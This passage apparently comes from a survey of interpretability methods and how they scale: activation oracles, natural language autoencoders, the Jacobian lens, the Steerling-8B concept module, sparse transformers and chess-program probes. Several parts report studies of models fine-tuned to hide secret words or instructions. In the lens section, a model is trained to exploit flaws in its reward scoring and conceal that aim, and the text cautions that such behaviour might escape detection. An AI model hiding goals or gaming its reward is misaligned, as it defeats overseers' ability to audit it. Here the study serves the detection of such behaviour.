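The number of steps also depends on the tool used to trace them. For one prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The cross-layer path is shorter partly because that transcoder merges latents that repeat the same information from layer to layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", it replaced a seven-step chain of latents for Copenhagen with latents in the first layer. These figures compare two tools on the same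 prompt, so they are not evidence about whether larger models take more steps.

Larger models may also reuse more of their circuits. Anthropic reports that circuits shared between languages become more common as models grow, and that the proportion of latents shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. If a model uses one circuit to find opposites in English, French and Chinese, a researcher has to work out one mechanism instead of three. A larger model could therefore use more components for each behaviour but need fewer separate explanations.

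## Language models trained to describe activations in words

An attribution graph leaves a person with hundreds of latents to group and interpret by hand. Another approach is to give an activation to a language model and ask what it represents. GPT-4 explained GPT-2's neurons one at a time, but newer explainer models take a whole activation vector and describe it in free text, without using a dictionary of latents. The AI-assisted overseer that Hubinger imagined could use such an explainer on a model too complex to study by hand. This would help only if the descriptions are true and the explainer improves as fast as the models it describes grow more complex.

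### Putting questions to an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four subject models to answer questions about the original models' activations. A prompt to the oracle might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the first three question marks holds the place of one activation from layer 18 of the subject model. After the oracle's second layer, the procedure adds the activation v to the oracle's own residual stream h at that position, rescaled to the same length as h:

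h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The rest of the oracle then runs as usual and writes an answer. The rescaling lets the same oracle read activations from several layers, or the difference between two activations, but the oracle receives only the direction of v, not its length.

The oracles trained on about a million examples of three tasks:

- answering questions about an assistant's instructions, such as what tone it should take, from activations in the conversation
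- answering yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true
- predicting up to 20 tokens that come before or after a stretch of text, from the activations on that stretch.

The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Oracles trained on all three tasks did best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, and the tests were quite unlike the training.

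### Secrets that the prompt doesn't contain

An oracle can give right answers without revealing anything new about the model, like a probe that detects only the wording of a text. It could recover the input text from the activations, which researchers call text inversion, and then answer from that text.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested the oracles on knowledge that fine-tuning had put into a model's weights. In the Taboo test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had trained only on the original Gemma, so it had to get each secret word from the fine-tuned version's activations. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses internals. On a test with Llama 3.3 70B, the oracle recovered hidden instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. This result is weaker evidence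 because the prompt contained the instructions in base64, so the oracle might have recovered the encoded text and decoded it itself.

In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models on the tastes and backgrounds of 100 fictional people. For example, they gave a model only the sentence "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for her favourite food. On the open models, the oracle was right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a copy without oracle training. These scores are low, but the fine-tuned models were themselves inconsistent, answering over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but doing little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

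The results show that an oracle's answers can carry information from inside the model, but not that any particular answer does. The oracles also did not indicate which answers were guesses.

### Vague and invented answers

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda criticized activation oracles in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (March 2026). According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), they described oracles that invented facts or gave answers too generic to be wrong, and warned that text inversion could explain the oracles' successes. On tasks such as detecting sycophancy, the oracles scored close to chance.

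Bauer and colleagues attribute the sycophancy result largely to the way it was scored. Oracles based on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything, which is right half the time on a balanced test, but they still give "Yes" a higher score on sycophantic examples than on others. On one such test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.83. Using that signal requires choosing a threshold from labelled examples, as with a linear probe. Oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained further on a set of narrow tasks never did better than simple linear probes. An oracle is therefore more useful for open-ended questions than for detecting a concept that a researcher can name in advance.

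To discourage text inversion, Bauer and colleagues created new training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and ask about something in the second part that would be hard to predict from the text of the first part but that the activations might reveal. For example, it could ask whether the model is about to go back and check its arithmetic. The team also gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers, used more text that the subject model had written itself, and injected the activations more strongly.

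On the group's own benchmark, where 0 is chance, the new questions raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435. Answers became more specific, which is probably why invented details became more common at first, but each later change reduced them. The researchers describe the gains in capability as marginal but say the oracles are much easier to use. All of this work used Qwen3-8B, so it doesn't show whether the same changes would help with larger subject models.

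Answers are more reliable when an oracle gives the same one repeatedly. In a version of the Taboo test that uses a single activation, an oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues took ten answers and kept the result only if at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose to 94.3% in the cases that passed, but only 19.4% did, so the auditor would have no answer for the rest.

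In one comparison, the original oracle was asked why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. Given the activations on the last 50 tokens, it scored 2.10 out of 5, which was better than Qwen3-8B did with the full text, although the oracle had extra training in answering questions. Its score fell to 1.26 when it was given only the last activation.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

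Oracles learn partly from questions with known answers, which limits what they can reliably report. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, need no such answers. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe the two networks involved. A verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it. A reconstructor then receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Reinforcement learning trains both to maximise the reward

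r = −2(1 − c),

where c is the overlap between the original and rebuilt activations after rescaling both to the same length. The reward is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and −2 if the two are at right angles.

Suppose the activation comes from a question about French law. If the description is only "a text about France", the reconstructor can do little better than produce a typical activation for such texts. A description that also says the text is a question about law lets the reconstructor get closer to the original activation, so the reward favours informative descriptions.

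Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether the descriptions change systematically with the activation, using the publicly released autoencoders for four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They combined the activations for three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and had the verbaliser describe the result. The description named the expected fourth word, here "queen", 80% to 87% of the time, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. No text had produced the combined vector, so the verbaliser wasn't just recovering the text behind it. But the vector probably resembles the ordinary activation for "queen", so naming that word doesn't show that the verbaliser can describe anything less obvious.

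The Taboo models provide better evidence. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbaliser describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. The most informative positions came before the user's message, where the text is the same for every prompt and both models. Text inversion can't reveal the secret there, because the two models differ only in their weights.

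A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Suppose the verbaliser writes "the speaker is in Boston" whenever a text is polite. The reconstructor can learn that "Boston" means politeness, and the reward will be high although the description is false. The reconstructor can also learn to ignore an invented detail, so that including it doesn't lower the reward. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that training the two networks together increases the risk of descriptions that have no basis in the activation.

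### The part of an activation that a model can put into words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, at Anthropic, took a more direct approach, published in July 2026. They calculated which words an activation makes a model more likely to say. Their method, the Jacobian lens, has three steps:

1. Calculate how a small change to the activation at one layer would change the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change.
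2. Average the Jacobians over many positions in 1,000 passages, to give one matrix J for each layer.
3. Multiply an activation by J and then by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The averaging removes effects specific to one passage and leaves the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although that word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

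The lens gives each token a direction. The researchers define the verbalizable space as the set of all sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. This space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the activations.

The small share inside the space had a large effect on what the model could report and reason about. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed Sonnet's answer from 8 to 6. The researchers also split the model's representations of various concepts into parts inside and outside the space. The inside part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. But when they asked Sonnet to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped the inside parts of two concepts, the new concept entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside parts with equal strength did so in 5%.

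Much of the model's other processing didn't depend on the space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the space as Sonnet read a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the most active directions cut accuracy to almost zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step, but barely affected performance on multiple-choice exams or sentiment judgements.

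The lens can therefore reveal unspoken reasoning while missing most of what an activation contains. In one test, the researchers applied it to a model trained to exploit flaws in the systems that scored its answers, and to hide that aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's readouts for this model even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in those for a comparison model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues caution, however, that a well-practised harmful behaviour might become automatic and bypass the space.

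The lens is also limited to single tokens, so "blackmail" appears only as "black". To read longer phrases, the researchers trained a verbaliser for Claude Haiku 4.5 against a reconstructor they had already trained and frozen. The reconstructor can't adapt to a private code, so the phrases should be less likely to contain invented content. The phrases explained 31% of the variance after a rescaling that evens it out across directions. This is considerably less than natural language autoencoders achieve, though the researchers suggest their method may extract only what lies in the verbalizable space.

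### Whether the reader keeps pace with its subject

Activation Oracles have an advantage over earlier automated explainers because each oracle starts as a copy of the model it explains, so a laboratory that trains a more capable model also gets a more capable oracle. Training the oracle took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 on a slightly newer chip for Llama 3.3 70B, so GPU-hours grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If the oracle's training set stays the same size while developers train larger models on more data, training the oracle will take less compute relative to training the model it explains.

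A developer who distrusts a large model might prefer to have a smaller, trusted model describe its activations, rather than a copy of the large model. The smaller model's descriptions would probably be less accurate, however. Karvonen and colleagues cite a finding by Li and colleagues that models explain their own computations better than other models do.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed.

| Test | Results by subject model |
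|---|---|
| Oracle recalls facts about fictional people | About 14% for open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters; 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Autoencoder names the fourth word of an analogy, read at the word itself | 80–87% for all four models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters |
| The same, read at the end of the prompt | 87% for the 70B model; much weaker for the others |
| Autoencoder reconstructs activations of lightly fine-tuned versions | Noticeable loss only for the 70B model |
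| Exchanging an intermediate concept changes the answer | 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 70% for Sonnet 4.5, 70% for Opus 4.5 |

Few of these differences are good evidence about size. Claude 3.5 Haiku's oracle was trained differently from the open models' oracles, and it may have had an easier task if fine-tuning stored the facts more clearly. The 70B model is the only Llama among the models the autoencoders describe, so its results could reflect its model family rather than its size. The difference between Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude models is 8 prompts out of 50, which could be due to chance.

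When Claude models were told to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept tended to appear in the lens more often in larger models. This could mean that larger models control the verbalizable space better, or that the lens works better on them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues say they don't know how the space changes with model size.

As models grow, descriptions could stay accurate but cover less of what each activation contains. An oracle describes only what someone asks about, and a paragraph of fixed length leaves out more when the activation contains more. Researchers could measure this with natural language autoencoders by limiting descriptions to 20, 50 and 100 words, and finding how many words it takes to explain, say, half the variance in activations at each size of one model family. If larger models needed longer descriptions, people would have more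 to read for every activation, however capable the model writing the descriptions was.

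## Models trained to be interpretable

Researchers use probes, SAEs and activation oracles to study what a finished model has learned. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for storing concepts in a form people can read, so some have changed the training instead.

An early attempt came from Anthropic in 2022. Softmax linear units change the function that turns each MLP neuron's input into its output. The new function is

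output = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ),

where xᵢ is the neuron's input and the sum covers every neuron in the layer. If one of four neurons has an input of 4 and the others have 0, that neuron outputs 3.8. If all four have an input of 1, each outputs only 0.25. This discourages the network from spreading a feature over many neurons. In blind tests, people could suggest a meaning for a larger share of the neurons, and the models performed about as well as before.

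However, Anthropic also found signs that the change had hidden some features while making others clearer. A normalisation step after the function rescales the outputs, so the network can still pass on features as patterns of small activations, which a person looking for strong activations would miss. A constraint may push information out of one place and into another that is harder to read, which is also a concern for later designs.

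### The concept module in Steerling-8B

The largest recent attempt is Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work at Guide Labs, which builds interpretable models and offers Steerling through a product called Clarity. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the results, and it made the measurements of Steerling reported below.

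Steerling is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words in blocks of 64 tokens instead of always writing the next word. Most of it is an ordinary transformer with 32 layers. The unusual part is a concept module between the last layer and the output matrix, which splits the final activation h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, is a sum of directions for 33,732 labelled concepts, each multiplied by a strength between 0 and 1. The second, û, is a similar sum for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns, and ε is the remainder. The finished model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unnamed concepts at each token. Because the output matrix is linear, the score of every possible word is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

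To create the labels, Guide Labs had a language model write short tags for 44 million passages, which produced 14 million different tags. The team grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then labelled the roughly 1.2 trillion tokens of training text. Nearly all the labels are topics, such as academic and commercial publishing. About 80 describe tone, and only eight concern alignment.

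In a test of 100 concepts, people saw only the words most strongly associated with each one. They judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and flagged 17% as incoherent. In a follow-up on 34 concepts, they rated the fit of Guide Labs' labels at 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels that other people had written. The labels seem as good as human ones, but some of the word groups they describe do not form clear concepts.

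Training combines four losses:

- The language loss rewards the model for predicting masked words.
- The concept loss rewards it for predicting each passage's labels. A label doesn't specify which token expresses the concept, so the model combines its estimates. If it gives a concept probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens, the probability that at least one expresses it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.
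- The reconstruction loss trains û to match what the correct labelled concepts leave over, which shrinks ε.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between k̂ and û, so that the unnamed concepts don't duplicate the labelled ones.

Early in training, the module mostly receives the correct labels instead of the model's predictions. This makes the model less likely to encode other information in a labelled concept. For example, if a concept labelled "sports" also encoded gender, its label would be incomplete.

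### Four metrics and their trends

Guide Labs trained small models with the concept module in both a diffusion and an ordinary next-word design. It used four compute budgets, the largest 31 times the smallest. Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these models. The company's claim about three orders of magnitude is therefore based on small models that cover a much narrower range, plus Steerling, which exists only in the diffusion design.

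Two of the four metrics are the concept loss and the independence loss, measured on text held out from training. The third, concept contribution, is the share of a word's score that comes from concepts. If the labelled concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder contribute a, b and c, it is

(|a| + |b|) / (|a| + |b| + |c|).

For the fourth, known concept alignment, a language model is given the words that each labelled direction promotes most and rates from 1 to 5 how well they fit the label.

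All four measures improved with compute in both designs. In the curves fitted to the small diffusion models, concept contribution rose from about 0.72 at the smallest budget to 0.82 at the largest, and alignment rose from 2.8 to 3.6. The independence loss fell from about 15 to 7, while the concept loss changed by less than 0.002. Madsen and colleagues then used the small models to predict Steerling's results, once from compute alone and once from its parameter and training token counts.

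| Metric | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs' own summary, *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), says that Steerling's independence loss was better than predicted. That is true of the prediction from compute, but the loss was two and a half times higher than the other prediction, which comes from a curve that fits the small models better.

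In the second set of curves, the concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with more parameters, while alignment improved mainly with more training tokens. A larger model trained on the same text should therefore detect the labelled concepts better, but its directions for those concepts wouldn't match their labels much better.

Some problems appeared in Steerling's full-size run that Guide Labs had not seen in its small test runs. The independence loss rose sharply in the last third of the main training, and roughly a third of the less frequent concepts stayed inactive even when researchers added those concepts' directions to the model's activations. Guide Labs then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens with changed losses, which brought the independence loss down. This training included short phases that taught the model to respond to added directions. But the independence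 loss rose again, from 1.55 to 2.86, when Guide Labs later trained the model to follow instructions.

### What the metrics miss

The concept loss is an average over all 33,732 labels, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. In one validation test, the labelling model assigned about eight labels per passage. A model that gave every label a probability of 8 in 33,732, regardless of the text, would have a concept loss of about 0.0022, and Steerling's is 0.002. The loss is therefore a very weak measure of how well Steerling detects concepts. An AUROC for each concept would be more useful.

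Concept contribution can be high even when the remainder determines the answer. If the labelled concepts add 5 to a word's score, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1, the metric is 10/11, or 91%. The final score, however, is 1, which equals the remainder's contribution. The metric also counts unnamed concepts the same as labelled ones, so a model could score 100% without using any labelled concepts.

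The independence loss doesn't adjust for the lengths of the two vectors, so a model could cut the loss to a quarter by halving û, without making the two parts any less correlated.

The most serious gap is the computation before the concept module, where 32 layers do most of the processing. If Steerling completed the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the module might show that a concept for state capitals raised the score of "Austin", but not whether the model had first derived that Dallas is in Texas. The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku did show this intermediate step in that model. Steerling can also estimate which words in the prompt influenced an answer, but not how the layers combined them. Madsen and colleagues state that they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

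The three parts always add up to h, but only because ε is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. An SAE on an ordinary model gives an equally exact split if its reconstruction error counts as a third part. Steerling differs because its training encouraged the model to rely on the concepts.

Some evidence suggests that the labelled directions affect what the model writes. When Guide Labs added a concept's direction to the activations, a language model rated the resulting text 1.25 out of 2 for the concept's presence and 1.06 for quality. Naming the concept in a prompt instead, which was tested on an earlier checkpoint, scored lower for presence (0.91) but higher for quality (1.59).

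### What the module costs

To measure how much the module reduces capability, Guide Labs also trained small models without it. With ten times as much compute, the loss of the best next-word model fell by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the figures were 11% and 15%. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module reduces capability by a small amount that stays fixed as scale increases.

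The faster improvement with the module is probably misleading, as the researchers acknowledge. The list of concepts is the same for every model, so the module makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest one and only 4% in Steerling. This puts the smallest models at an unusual disadvantage, which makes the larger ones look better by comparison. Steerling's loss was 2.72, higher than both the 2.61 predicted by the researchers' preferred curve and the 2.25 predicted by a straight-line continuation of the trend. These results give no sign that the penalty grows with size, but measuring it at 8 billion parameters would require a version of Steerling trained without the module.

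The small drop in performance also depends on keeping the unexplained remainder, ε. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing ε forced everything through concepts. This raised the loss sharply and reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible continuations, from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. Guide Labs kept the remainder because of this drop in performance.

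The base version of Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%. Steerling beat two of them, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, and the best, OLMo 2 7B, scored 67.3%. Steerling's result is respectable given that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. But they also differed in their data and training methods, so the gap doesn't measure the concept module's effect on performance. The version of Steerling trained to follow instructions was further behind similar models, averaging 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five such models.

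### Transformers with almost no connections

OpenAI has tried a stricter method that applies to the whole network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while holding most of their weights at zero. After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept every entry at first, then gradually fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so a neuron can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream.

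The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation, and counted the circuit's connections. At the same overall prediction loss, circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models.

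The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. This is strong evidence that the researchers had understood the circuit. However, they chose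 the three circuits they studied by hand for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day on each.

A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, but that the same isn't true of ordinary models. The tests included OpenAI's coding model and, for comparison, the 70-million-parameter Pythia.

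The effect of size depends on whether one counts all of a model's weights or only the nonzero ones. Making a model sparser while keeping the total number of weights fixed shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Widening it while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrinks its circuits and improves its predictions, because the same number of connections is spread over more neurons. Gao and colleagues have not managed to increase the number of nonzero weights beyond tens of millions while keeping the models interpretable. They describe these models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

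Sparse models might help explain existing ordinary models. The researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two at each layer. The results are preliminary, and any translation errors would leave part of the ordinary model unexplained, as SAE errors do.

### Whether training sets the trend

Guide Labs says its training recipe reverses the usual trend, in which larger models become harder to interpret. But detection did not follow that trend. Wu and Wei found that probes for truth and harmful requests became more accurate in larger models with ordinary training, so labelled concepts should be easier to detect in larger models with or without the module.

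OpenAI's SAEs explained less of larger models in the GPT-4 family when the number of active latents was fixed. By contrast, concepts accounted for a larger share of the output in Guide Labs' small models as compute increased, even though the number of concepts and the limit on active ones stayed the same. However, the two groups used different measures, and Guide Labs' metrics apply only to models with the module. Researchers could test whether training made the difference by fitting SAEs of a fixed width to the final layers of the models without the module and calculating the same share. If that share also rose with scale, the final layer or the metric would explain the increase, rather than the training method.

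The sparse transformers give better evidence that training matters. A wider network can represent more features or keep the same number further apart, and ordinary training favours whichever improves prediction. When OpenAI fixed the number of connections, extra width made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. So the trend in larger networks results at least partly from how people train them.

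These results don't show that a frontier model could be both interpretable and competitive. Guide Labs kept the list of concepts fixed, and OpenAI got its favourable result with a fixed number of connections. A much more capable model would probably need more concepts and more connections, and OpenAI's method already runs into difficulty when the number of connections grows.

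## Human understanding of concepts in superhuman chess and Go programs

Steerling's labels stand for things people already have words for, but a program that plays chess better than any person presumably uses some ideas nobody has named. Chess and Go programs therefore let researchers test whether people can understand a system that is clearly better than they are at its task.

The best-studied case is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started with random parameters and learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Any concept it shares with people must therefore come from the game, not from copying human play. AlphaZero also helps to separate playing strength from network size, because the main part of its chess network has only about 24 million parameters, a fifth as many as the smallest GPT-2.

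The network is superhuman only with search. Given a position, it outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result, and a search procedure uses these to explore continuations. Most of the studies below examine the network alone, which is much weaker. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, ran the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, in online games without search. Its ratings were between 2,099 and 2,306, which is strong for an amateur but far below the best human players.

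### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in the network. They took many of them from Stockfish 8, an older engine that evaluates positions with a human-written formula combining separate scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats and other features. They also defined 116 concepts that were more specific, such as forks and pins.

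For each concept, they fitted linear probes at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during a million training steps. The probes learned from up to 100,000 positions from human games. Each layer outputs 16,384 numbers, so the researchers used a penalty that sets most of a probe's weights to zero. For concepts with a numerical value, they scored the probe on new positions by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

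where c is the true value, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board and probes that had to predict random numbers.

Many concepts became easier to detect with probes as AlphaZero trained. The probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation did badly for the first 16,000 steps, but from 64,000 steps its r² was above 0.75 after ten layers. Its accuracy levelled off at about 128,000 steps. Probes for many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run gave similar results.

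A few concepts became harder to read in the later layers of well-trained networks. Probes for threats and for two of Stockfish's measures of material worked best in an early layer and much worse in later ones. For one of these measures, material imbalance, the late-layer decline appeared only after about 100,000 training steps, so this concept became harder to read in those layers as the program improved.

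The most likely reason is that AlphaZero values material differently from Stockfish. Stockfish's measure includes adjustments for the position, while a plain difference in piece counts became easier to read in later layers. Another possible reason is that the network uses Stockfish-like information in its early layers and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

A probe's errors can also reveal what a network has learned. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 where the estimate favoured White too much, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for such captures because its search handles them separately, but AlphaZero's network apparently accounts for them. A chess player could easily understand these errors. However, they were only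 the most extreme ones, and many of the rest may be noise.

The probes don't show that AlphaZero uses the concepts, and it is hard to test whether it does by changing one concept at a time. For example, a pinned queen shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so removing one threat creates another. Researchers could change the network's activations instead of the board, but that might produce a state that never occurs in play.

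### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Probes of this kind can find only concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and to teach them to grandmasters. The method has four steps:

1. Choose positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero prefer different moves, so that the stronger one may know something the other doesn't.
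2. In each position, compare the continuation that AlphaZero's search prefers with others that it rejects, and extract a direction that separates their activations.
3. Test whether the concept is teachable, by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that express it strongly. Keep the concept if this version then chooses the stronger one's moves more often in new positions of the same kind.
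4. Test whether the concept is novel, by comparing it with directions that are common in AlphaZero's own games and in human games.

In the second step, the method looks for a vector v such that

v·z⁺ > v·z⁻,

where z⁺ is the activation after a move in the preferred continuation and z⁻ the activation at the same point in a rejected one. It favours vectors with few nonzero entries. For example, suppose the preferred line produces activations (3, 1) and then (4, 2), while a rejected line produces (1, 1) and then (2, 2). The vector (1, 0) separates them, because it gives scores of 3 and 4 for the preferred line and 1 and 2 for the other. Nobody has to know in advance what the vector means.

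The novelty test measures how well a concept can be rebuilt from the main directions in the activations from AlphaZero's games and, separately, from human games. A concept counts as novel if AlphaZero's directions rebuild it better than the same number of human ones. A concept that passes is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, but people may still have thought of it. The teachability test doesn't show that people can learn the concept, because its student is another AlphaZero network.

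Four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title then took part in the study. They first chose moves in a set of positions, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. They received no verbal description of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

All four improved. Three of them had 12 puzzles in each phase, and their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58% and from 25% to 42%. The fourth had 16, and their score rose from 38% to 44%, a gain of one puzzle. Overall, correct answers rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52.

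This result is suggestive, but the study tested only four grandmasters. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, there would still have been a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved. The study also had no comparison group. Grandmasters who saw AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions might have improved too, by learning how the program tends to play or what kind of answer the puzzles required. The new positions might also have been slightly easier.

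A better experiment would teach each player one concept and test them on two. If players improved more on the concept they had studied, they would probably have learned that concept and not just AlphaZero's general style. The existing results show that top players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves by studying examples, but they don't show what the players learned.

### Looking ahead in Leela Chess Zero

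A person who finds a strong sacrifice usually looks a few moves ahead, but a network without search might just recognise a familiar pattern. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence that Leela's network looks ahead too. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can study what it stores at each square.

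"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker network finds difficult, and paired each with a slightly changed board on which the right move no longer worked. Patching in the changed board's activations one square at a time showed that the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect on Leela's choice of first move. The paper also found an attention head that carries information from that square back to the square of the first move, and a probe could predict the second move from the activations.

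*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this to the fifth and seventh moves of a sequence, counting both players' moves. Information about the seventh move was faint, but a probe still read it more accurately from Leela than from a random network. Leela also evaluates alternative lines. In positions with two good lines, disrupting the squares involved in one often made it play the other.

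The mechanism depends heavily on the type of puzzle. In puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that just moved and the player then plays on another square, disrupting the attention head that Jenner's group found roughly halved the odds Leela gave the right move. In puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square, no single head had a strong effect. The clearest account of Leela's look-ahead therefore covers only some of its tactics. Cruz also found that probes can read the opponent's future moves, but that patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect.

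### Correct answers that Leela overrides

Sandmann and colleagues asked whether Leela plays the moves its look-ahead finds. They used the logit lens, which sends a middle layer's activations straight to the network's output stage to show what move the network would play at that point. The early layers play very badly. The policy read from the layer labelled 11 had a rating of 1,117, compared with 2,268 for the full network, so most of the improvement comes in the last few layers.

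In one puzzle, the preferred move changes from layer to layer. The winning line is a knight check on g3, where a pawn can capture the knight, followed by checkmate on h6. Before any layer has processed the position, the lens favours queen moves. It favours captures in the early layers, checks by layer 9, and a slower rook move at layer 12. The knight sacrifice becomes the top choice only in the final output. Every earlier choice loses, but a chess player can see why someone might consider each one.

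In other puzzles, the correct move appears in a middle layer and then disappears. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that Leela solved under otherwise similar criteria. Of the forgotten solutions, 87% involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced them with a quiet move. Its separate estimate of the game's result nearly always favoured the position after the correct move over the position after the move it chose.

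Leela still solved 63% of the puzzles just before its final feed-forward layer, and all three of Jenner's tests found look-ahead in them. These results suggest that the middle layers didn't find the correct moves just by luck, although they often favour checks and captures, and about three-quarters of the correct moves are checks and a similar share are captures. The layers near the end gave more weight to safe play. When the researchers pushed the activations away from these preferences, Leela solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles.

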